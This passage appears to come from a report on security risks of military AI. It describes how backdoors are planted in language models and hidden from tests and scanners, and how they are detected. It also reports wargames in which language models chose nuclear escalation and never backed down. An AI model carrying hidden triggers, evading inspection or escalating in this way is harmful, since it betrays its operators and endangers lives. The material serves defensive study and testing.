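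Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' poisoned models. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks. An attacker targeting armed forces could use a weapons programme's name as the trigger. The name would appear naturally in military files, but a commercial developer would have little reason to test it.

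Specialised methods remove backdoors better than ordinary safety training does. In *latent adversarial training*, engineers disturb the model's internal calculations to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well anyway, so they don't need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved removal in the models tested. *LLM Forensics* (2026) finds that, in backdoors that switch a model's language, an internal signal can detect the trigger without controlling the response. Deleting the first suspicious signal an engineer finds may therefore leave the backdoor working, though the researchers suppressed it by removing certain other signals.

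Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) still consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem, and they warn that a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. Their paper, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency began in 2019 to find backdoors, which it calls Trojans.

### A proof that some backdoors escape inspection

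Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can find certain backdoors. They considered a customer who hires a dishonest company to train a classifier.

The proof for customers with only black-box access covers any classifier and relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company adds such a check to the classifier. If certain details of an input form a valid signature for the rest of it, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. Finding even one input that exposes the backdoor would require forging a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. But a customer who could read the code might notice the signature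 check.

A different construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network in the normal way. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the classifier's answer by altering an input slightly. The customer could detect the pattern only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

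If these assumptions hold, a buyer can't rely on any scanner to certify every possible model as clean. The theorem doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable, and the white-box proof doesn't cover large language models, in which training changes all the layers. It also assumes that the attacker runs the training, so it doesn't apply to someone who only posts web pages. A buyer could defeat the white-box construction by choosing the random numbers herself, which is a reason to supervise how a supplier builds a model as well as inspect the result.

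### Searching for an unknown trigger

A scanner can't try every trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, triggers of three tokens. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is longer, at five tokens.

TrojAI's teams mostly used two approaches. Some looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which is fast but works poorly on large models. Others used *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that could cause it. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, but they think large language models have too many possible text inputs for traditional methods to be computationally feasible.

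Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to shorten the search for a trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. When given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, such a model will often write out pieces of its training data, including the trigger. Their scanner prompts the model this way under 510 settings and collects the strings that recur.

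The scanner then tests whether each string acts like a trigger. If it does, the model should process the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output should become more predictable and move away from its normal answer. The scanner tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one often works. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

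The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of them would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

Bullwinkel's team compared it with two scanners from 2025. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output. ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in a prompt, and it requires knowledge of what the real backdoor does.

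| Poisoned model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |

The comparison is only approximate. The team tested 12, 12 and 6 poisoned models of these types, and BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of those totals.

Microsoft (2026) cautions that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and should be only one of several defences. An attacker who knows the method could also train the model to ignore partial triggers.

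The search is harder when the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. They then trained a clean public model on ordinary prompts until its internal calculations matched the suspect model's. The clean model learned the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the two still differed on prompts close to the trigger.

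The method ranks topics for a person to examine and doesn't give a verdict. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ten highest-ranked topics scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter model, compared with 0.01 for a random order. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the score was 0.34. The researchers also added a few topics close to the triggers to their test prompts. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such topics, but a military tester who doesn't know the trigger can't ensure that theirs does. When the researchers tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence of memorised poison.

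Other detectors monitor the model while it is in use. Anthropic researchers built a simple detector, or *probe*, that reads the internal calculations of the Sleeper Agents models. Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that wouldn't, the probe scored the first higher over 99% of the time. The researchers built it without knowing the trigger, but it can warn only when the trigger appears, which in a weapon may leave no time to react.

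### Known attacks and suspected ones

The researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments themselves. The best-documented attacks on AI supply chains outside the laboratory involve ordinary malware. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch. Smith and Ingram report that it collected user names and files from the computers that installed it. People have also uploaded model files containing malware, but that doesn't require changing what the model has learned.

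The pro-Russian Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt to influence training data. Poisoning is a reasonable suspicion but has not been established, because a chatbot that searches the web could cite the network's sites without having trained on them.

There appears to be no publicly known case of an enemy planting a backdoor in a military model. Reese and colleagues call the threat a national-security concern, but their example, an intrusion detector that lets an attacker's traffic through, is hypothetical. The Department likewise claims only that an AI supplier could hide a backdoor in its own model. As with prompt injection, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence of safety, and nobody has a reason to look for a backdoor that hasn't been used.

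Even a confirmed trigger may not prove sabotage. TrojAI's researchers found that models develop "natural Trojans" when they learn a misleading shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. If a contractor's model ignores any launcher parked beside a red barn, a traitor may have tampered with it or someone may have chosen the training photographs carelessly, but the enemy can exploit the flaw either way.

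### Buying and adapting a model

A military buyer can ask for a *provenance record*, which lists where the data and base model came from and who changed them. Reese and colleagues recommend checking provenance, but no buyer could read a whole pretraining set. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need over 6,000 years to read 260 billion tokens. Reading the 24,500 fine-tuning examples at a minute each would take about ten weeks. Careful readers might still miss the poison, because some of the documents Hu's team wrote looked like routine technical notes.

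Smith and Ingram also recommend digital signatures. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the model file, called a *hash*, and signs it with a secret key. The buyer recalculates the hash and checks the signature. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, so the check reveals whether someone has altered the file since the supplier signed it, but not whether the model already had a backdoor. If engineers later compress the model for a drone, the hash changes, and they need to test and sign the new version.

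A US buyer has an obvious reason to distrust an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, but can run scanners on its published parameters. The buyer may trust an American company more, yet be unable to scan its model if the company offers access only through a remote service. The Department would then need the supplier, or an independent tester with access to the parameters, to carry out the scan.

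Hidden behaviour in a foreign model can have causes other than an enemy's backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, for possible censorship, and their method ranked politically sensitive topics far above chance. Censorship might reflect the developer's legal obligations rather than sabotage, but it would still matter to an analyst who used the model to summarise Chinese politics. A contractor might build on such a model without mentioning it, so a provenance record needs to name the base model.

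A contractor's fine-tuning is easier to check because the buyer can obtain the base model, a natural choice for the clean reference that Haselhorst's method needs. Comparing the two models could help expose a backdoor the contractor added, but not one already in the base model, since both would contain it.

If a buyer puts the chance of a backdoor at 2% before scanning, and Microsoft's scanner misses 12% of backdoors, as it did in a test on those with fixed outputs, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.25%. That estimate holds only for backdoors like those in the test. If the scanner can't detect a type of backdoor at all, a clean result leaves the chance of that type unchanged, at 2% in this example.

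The buyer can also limit what some backdoors can do by keeping the system off the internet. On an isolated network, Hu's agent could not download the attacker's program. Isolation would not stop a backdoor that makes a vision model ignore launchers marked with a yellow square, because the enemy can trigger it by painting the square.

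## Why the same flaw does more damage in war

A blind spot in a vision model does little harm if the model sorts holiday photographs, because nobody gains much by triggering it. In war, an enemy gains a great deal by triggering it and has the people and money to look for it. Armies also run many copies of the same software, often give crews only seconds to question its output, and connect it to weapons. Some of these concerns have good evidence, while others still rest mostly on argument.

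### Average risk and worst-case risk

A test on ordinary data measures a model's *average risk*. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting the input x in normal use, and L(x) the harm that follows from the model's answer to it. Then

average risk = Σ p(x) · L(x)

A rare input adds little to this sum, however badly the model handles it. But an enemy who can choose the input makes p(x) irrelevant. If A is the set of inputs that the enemy can produce, the defender also has to consider

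worst-case risk = max L(x), for x in A

Suppose a detector misses one missile launcher in 1,000, always because of an unusual shadow across the roof. If the enemy learns this and reproduces the shadow on one launcher in ten, the miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Laboratory evidence for this gap is strong. Madry's and Nasr's teams both used attacks tailored to particular models to defeat models that had done well in easier tests. In the field, however, the enemy has fewer inputs to choose from, gets less feedback, and risks revealing a trick by using it. There seem to be no public figures on how often real enemies succeed.

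In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) compares weapons with nuclear power stations and spacecraft, which also fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Unlike these systems, a weapon is used against an opponent who wants it to fail. That opponent may not need to break into a computer if they can exploit the machine's predictable behaviour, which Scharre calls *behavioural hacking*. Timing a Scud salvo for the hours when a Patriot's clock had drifted would have been an example.

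### A hundred drones with one flaw

Suppose an army sends 100 drones on a mission, and each has a 2% chance of failing for a reason of its own, such as a loose connector. The army will lose about two drones per mission. Now suppose the only danger is a software flaw that all 100 drones share, and each mission has a 2% chance of triggering it in all of them at once. The average loss is still two drones per mission, but on any given mission the army loses either all 100 or none.

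| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per mission | 2 drones | 2 drones |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 1.4 drones | 14 drones |
| Chance of losing no drones | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of losing 10 or more | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50 |

Most of the time, the fleet with the shared flaw looks better. It has a 67% chance of completing 20 trial missions without losing a drone, so its owners might think it the more reliable of the two. If drones fail independently, a commander who needs 95 and sends 100 will have enough about 98% of the time, but no number of spares protects against the shared flaw.

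These figures are for a flaw that appears at random. An enemy who knows the trigger can hold it back for 49 routine missions and use it on the fiftieth, when the drones are supporting a river crossing. The average loss is still two drones per mission, but the army loses all 100 during the crossing, when it needs them most.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If n is the number of drones, p the chance that any one fails, and ρ the correlation between two drones' failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the standard deviation of the number lost is

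√( n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ] )

If each of 100 drones has a 2% chance of failing and the correlation between any two drones' failures (ρ) is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 4.6 drones, over three times what it would be if the drones failed independently.

When eight US Air Force F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, a shared flaw shut down all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. Every aircraft had to cross the line, and doing so triggered the flaw without any enemy action. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Scharre takes the story from a retired general's remarks on television, so the details may be imprecise.

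People tend to fail in more varied ways than machines do. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake at once. Automation can weaken this protection by reducing the number of people involved. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. That saves a lot of labor, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

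The damage also depends on how long a weapon can act before somebody stops it. Scharre imagines the same faulty targeting software in several anti-radar weapons. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. Harpy, an Israeli munition, can circle for over two and a half hours looking for a radar to crash into, but each one can hit only one wrong target. A drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition. A person who had to approve each shot could stop the drone after the first mistake.

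Esti Peshin, a former head of the cyber division at Israel Aerospace Industries, warns in a Jerusalem Post opinion article that shared flaws can also come from civilian components. She gives no example of a military failure that began this way. An army can make its detectors less likely to fail together by buying different ones, since an attack designed for one often works less well on another. But it then has to train crews on several products and maintain them all.

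### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A clock error had let a Scud past the same air-defence system in 1991, but the 2003 shootdowns resulted largely from how crews and software worked together. Scharre reconstructs both shootdowns from Army research and a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department.

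The first aircraft was a British Tornado. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. An electronic identification system should have recognised the Tornado as friendly, but the system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The battery could not fire without human approval, but the operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the shot. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

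If three safeguards each fail independently one time in 100, all three fail together once in a million. If one of the three is an operator who approves whatever the software reports, only two safeguards remain, and both fail together once in 10,000.

After the Tornado shootdown, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to respond, but it was in an automatic mode, so it fired at once. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, and investigators could not establish why. The operator had either forgotten the mode or never known about it, so the error came more from misunderstanding the machine than from trusting it too much.

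Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against all its possible encounters with friendly aircraft, the system was very reliable. There were 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible encounters between them in the millions. If there were two million, the Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft once in a million encounters. A failure rate of one in 10,000, which might sound safe, would have meant 200 shootdowns.

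Scharre argues that human operators prevented these incidents from becoming a mass killing of friendly crews because they could halt the system after each mistake. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what a fully autonomous Patriot would have done. The humans in control were also slow to contain the problem. A day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar to protect himself.

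### How readily people follow bad advice

The Tornado's operator showed *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

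Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received an opinion from a supposed human analyst or AI system and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the opinion was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

The predicted rate at which people changed their answers on an AI's advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

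However, a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants got only 2.65 out of 5 aircraft right on average, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so these rates are a better measure of willingness to follow a machine than of bias.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group in 9.0%. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for practice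 scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

This is direct evidence that future officers resist bad advice better than civilians do, but the cadets' figure comes from only 20 mistakes. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI chatbots, although Kahn and colleagues don't think this matters. The comparison also can't show whether training made the difference, because West Point attracts and selects unusual students.

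A real operator may find the AI's answer harder to resist. Participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst using Maven may see the yellow box along with the picture. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An enemy who hides a launcher is trying to cause this kind of error.

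The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as sound judgement, which it normally would be, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A soldier whose well-tested detector is under attack is in a similar position, because the detector's test record no longer shows how far to trust it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Users may therefore be less likely to catch a model's worst failures when its average record is better.

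### Errors in a crisis

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. The case is good evidence that a sensor error can nearly lead to a decision about nuclear retaliation, but weaker evidence that this one would have started a war, because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

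Saltini argues that an enemy could cause such an error deliberately. Even if a state keeps AI out of its nuclear command, AI used to detect conventional attacks may supply information to nuclear commanders, and an enemy could make it report a threat that doesn't exist. She adds that a state whose networked conventional forces collapsed together might consider a limited nuclear strike to restore deterrence. Arif, in The Forge, also warns of escalation that neither government intended. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither author cites a case of this happening.

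Automated systems can also react to one another faster than people can intervene. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, and automated trading programs at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. Scharre points out that war has no outside regulator to impose a pause, so armed forces would have to build circuit breakers into their own systems.

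Even language models that nobody has tampered with might make a crisis worse by giving aggressive advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The two sides moved simultaneously, with options ranging from total surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. Only the side that had the accident knew, so the opponent could not tell whether the action was deliberate, just as it could not if a software error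 had caused it.

No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. With a deadline, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline, so a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have misjudged it.

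Payne's twenty-one games are a small sample, and those with deadlines also differed in what was at stake. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to keep fighting, and no people played the same games for comparison. The models commanded their countries, whereas armed forces mostly describe language models as aids to staff. Bad advice causes harm only if somebody acts on it, and the games don't measure how often leaders would follow it. They do show that these models could choose nuclear escalation in a game even when no enemy has tampered with them.

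### The case for fielding AI despite the risks

Armed forces have made other dangerous machines much safer. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003, when an admiral described the results to Congress, the Navy had lost only one more submarine, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. This record is strong evidence that discipline can prevent accidents, but weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody was trying to sink those submarines. Scharre also doubts that every military community could match the same standards.

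Layered safeguards can also work if they don't share a weakness. C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds, automatically tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire around them. A person then checks each target before the system shoots. The Army designed it after the Patriot shootdowns. Saltini wants crews to be able to return to manual control if an AI system behaves strangely, which is sensible as long as crews still practise working without the AI.

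People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Navy's investigation found, more narrowly, that the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. On either account, more trust in the computer might have saved the passengers.

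Kahn and colleagues found no sign that the cadets were better than the public at accepting correct advice. They counted algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the totals appear to include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. Even so, training soldiers to doubt a machine may not help them recognize when it is right.

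Human checks can also be too slow. Over 30 countries have supervised defences that can fire at aircraft, rockets or missiles without waiting for human approval, because a large salvo could overwhelm the crew. Scharre notes that in fast chess, with 30 to 60 seconds for a move, a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play and may make it worse. He is less convinced that armies need fully autonomous weapons for attack, since a nearby crew could often approve targets over a short-range radio link that is hard to jam.

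An army's rivals have fragile systems as well. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. Many of the Chinese defence experts who wrote them saw serious obstacles to military AI, including poor data and insecure networks. American flaws therefore don't automatically give China an advantage. But published articles may not reflect what Chinese commanders think, and a rival's flaws don't help a brigade whose own detector has missed a launcher.

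Delay can lead to deaths. In February 2005 US Marines in Iraq urgently requested about 1,200 vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs. The Department's inspector general later found that the Marine Corps had failed to act on the request, and the Department made such vehicles its top purchasing priority only in May 2007. The vehicles did not involve AI, and there seems to be no comparable study of lives lost through slow adoption of AI. The closest evidence is Bondar's estimate that machine-vision guidance makes Ukrainian drones several times more likely to hit their targets. If that is even roughly right, an army that waits for a better-tested version will miss many targets it could have hit.

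Whether to delay deployment depends on what the extra time would achieve. Suppose a new defence against drones would save 20 soldiers a month, and six more months of work would remove a flaw that could kill 300. Waiting would mean 120 more deaths from drones, so it would be worthwhile only if the enemy had more than a 40% chance of exploiting the flaw. If the flaw could kill 3,000, any chance above 4% would justify waiting. An army can count the soldiers it loses to drones each month, but the chance of an exploit depends on what the enemy has discovered, which the enemy will try to keep secret.

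## Testing, approving and repairing military AI

An army deciding whether to wait for a safer version of a system needs to know how often the current one fails. Testers can estimate this for ordinary conditions if they can run enough trials, but they have no comparable way to estimate how often an enemy will make the system fail. Their results also apply to a model that engineers may replace within months.

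### What a clean test can show

Before a target-recognition model enters service, the buyer usually gives it an *acceptance test* on pictures that its developers did not use for training. Even if the model gets all n pictures right, its failure rate may not be zero, because the buyer may have been lucky. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect result is

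(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would make a perfect result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under this "rule of three", 300 clean trials bound the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. A system that failed more often than that would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. The number of trials rises quickly as the bound gets tighter:

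| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Time needed at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 82 years |

A single failure would raise the number of trials needed for the last bound to about 474,000. Some weapons need an even lower failure rate. Patriot batteries may have had millions of encounters with friendly aircraft in 2003, and it would take three million trials without a failure to show that a battery fires in fewer than one in a million such encounters.

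Testing on stored pictures takes much less time than testing in flight. A computer that processes 100 pictures a second can get through 300,000 in 50 minutes. But test pictures often come from video, in which successive frames are nearly identical. If the 300,000 frames come from 1,000 clips, and the model gets each clip either entirely right or entirely wrong, the buyer has run only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 333.

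The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If 300 of 3,000 clean trials took place in fog, the overall bound is 0.1%, but the bound for a unit fighting in fog is 1%. If none took place in snow, the test gives no bound for snow.

A clean test result also applies to only one setting of the model, so if designers retune a detector from avoiding false alarms to avoiding misses, they need to test it again. The National Academies committee wants the Air Force to guard its test data, because an enemy who saw the test images could look for situations the test left out.

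Testers can run fewer trials if the model has a *monitor*, a separate program that takes over when the model's output goes outside set limits. If the model fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and the monitor misses at most one failure in 100, the two together let through at most one failure in 100,000 uses. Testers could support the first two figures with 3,000 clean trials of the model and 300 of the monitor, though their confidence in the combined figure would be closer to 90% than 95%.

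Each trial of the monitor requires a model failure, so the committee suggests causing failures deliberately, for instance with a simulated backdoor. The calculation assumes that real failures are as easy to catch as staged ones. A monitor can catch a drone that suddenly dives or a detector that reports nothing for an hour, but it will have trouble catching a detector that misses one launcher.

### What red teams add

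If only one input in a million triggers a flaw, 300,000 random trials have about a 26% chance of revealing it. A *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, might find it in an afternoon if one member has the right idea. Red teams can also combine attacks on the model with attacks on the network around it, as a real enemy would.

Captain Scott Pleasants, an Army Reserve officer, argues in Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) that defence AI needs this kind of testing before deployment, and that testers should attack the model as well as the surrounding network. He believes the armed forces do not systematically apply the public guides to such attacks. He gives no figures, but his complaint is plausible because GAO found that many weapon programmes do their cybersecurity assessments late or not at all.

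A red team can find flaws but can't prove that none remain. The rule of three doesn't apply to its failed attacks, because they are not a random sample of what an enemy will try. A thousand failed prompt injections may mean that the model is robust or that nobody on the team thought of the right wording. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had looked nearly perfect in their developers' tests. The National Academies committee calls testing every possible backdoor trigger "intractable", and scanners narrow the search only for some kinds of backdoor.

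Two teams testing the same system can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the first team found two thirds of the second team's flaws. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total, of which the teams have found 25. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same tools, because they will then tend to find and miss the same flaws.

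DARPA, the Department's research agency, has paid for some of the tools that red teams use. From about 2020, its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) funded research on defences against adversarial examples, but it did not produce a defence that stops every attack. The programme's researchers published Armory, which runs attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. These tools let different laboratories test a defence in the same way.

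SABER, DARPA's newer programme, aims to build a military red team that can attack AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles in realistic exercises, using methods from physical patches to electronic warfare. There appear to be no published measurements from it yet, so outsiders cannot tell how well the vehicles withstand these attacks.

### Permission to run a system

An American military system normally needs an *authority to operate* before it can handle live data on a military network. The system's owners judge how much harm a breach would do, choose security controls to match, and install them. Assessors then check the controls, and a designated official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can attach conditions to the approval or refuse it. Chiulli held this role when he wrote his 2025 memo on NGC2.

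The controls mostly cover areas such as logins, encryption and software updates, so a system can satisfy all of them and still mislabel a bus as a missile launcher.

Authorisations have traditionally lasted for up to three years, which suits software that rarely changes. In September 2025 the Department announced a new process that relies more on automated checks and continuous monitoring. Congress has also ordered an "expedited review process" for products that need an authority to operate, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications specialists.

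Axios reports that security teams keep scanning NGC2's applications while soldiers use them. Army Cyber Command has run its own assessments alongside the field tests and passed the findings to the developers. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the system, said that taking a finished product apart to scan it "would take forever". He is probably right about ordinary code, but scanning code doesn't show whether an updated vision model still recognises a launcher.

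Operational testers are supposed to check how a system performs when ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous strength, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save over $300 million a year.

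The armed services run many tests themselves, but the service that tests a weapon also wants to buy it. The office exists to check this conflict of interest. Under the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, the office must also judge whether testers have tried those weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures. The cut came while the amount of AI that needed this scrutiny was growing.

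### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this rule, a commander can assess an area, decide to launch a weapon there and let it find its own targets, without a person approving each one.

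According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". Under the 2026 defence act, the Department must tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, giving its reasons and how long it expects the waiver to last. Basumallik and colleagues note that the rule does not require a further notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

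Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, do not need this senior review. It can be hard to tell whether a weapon meets this definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the targets still count as selected by a person.

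The article also points out that some drones could attack without an operator's consent, but their owners have chosen to keep a person in control. An army could remove that control by changing its operating rules, without altering the model. Any test that relied on an operator to reject wrong targets would then no longer reflect how the weapon is used.

American doctrine may be moving in that direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers targeting guidance that the military revised in April 2026. The guidance describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

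On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Department does not appear to have publicly announced a new version. An earlier law requires the Department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

### The 2026 defence act and its possible successor

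The National Defense Authorization Act is the main annual law on US defence policy. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must cover model files that carry code, tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, stolen models, jailbreaks and attacks through suppliers. The list does not name painted patches or decoys, perhaps because its drafters thought of AI security as a branch of cybersecurity. The Department also had to send Congress a review of its current practices by 31 August. It does not appear to have published the policy or the review, though it may have completed them.

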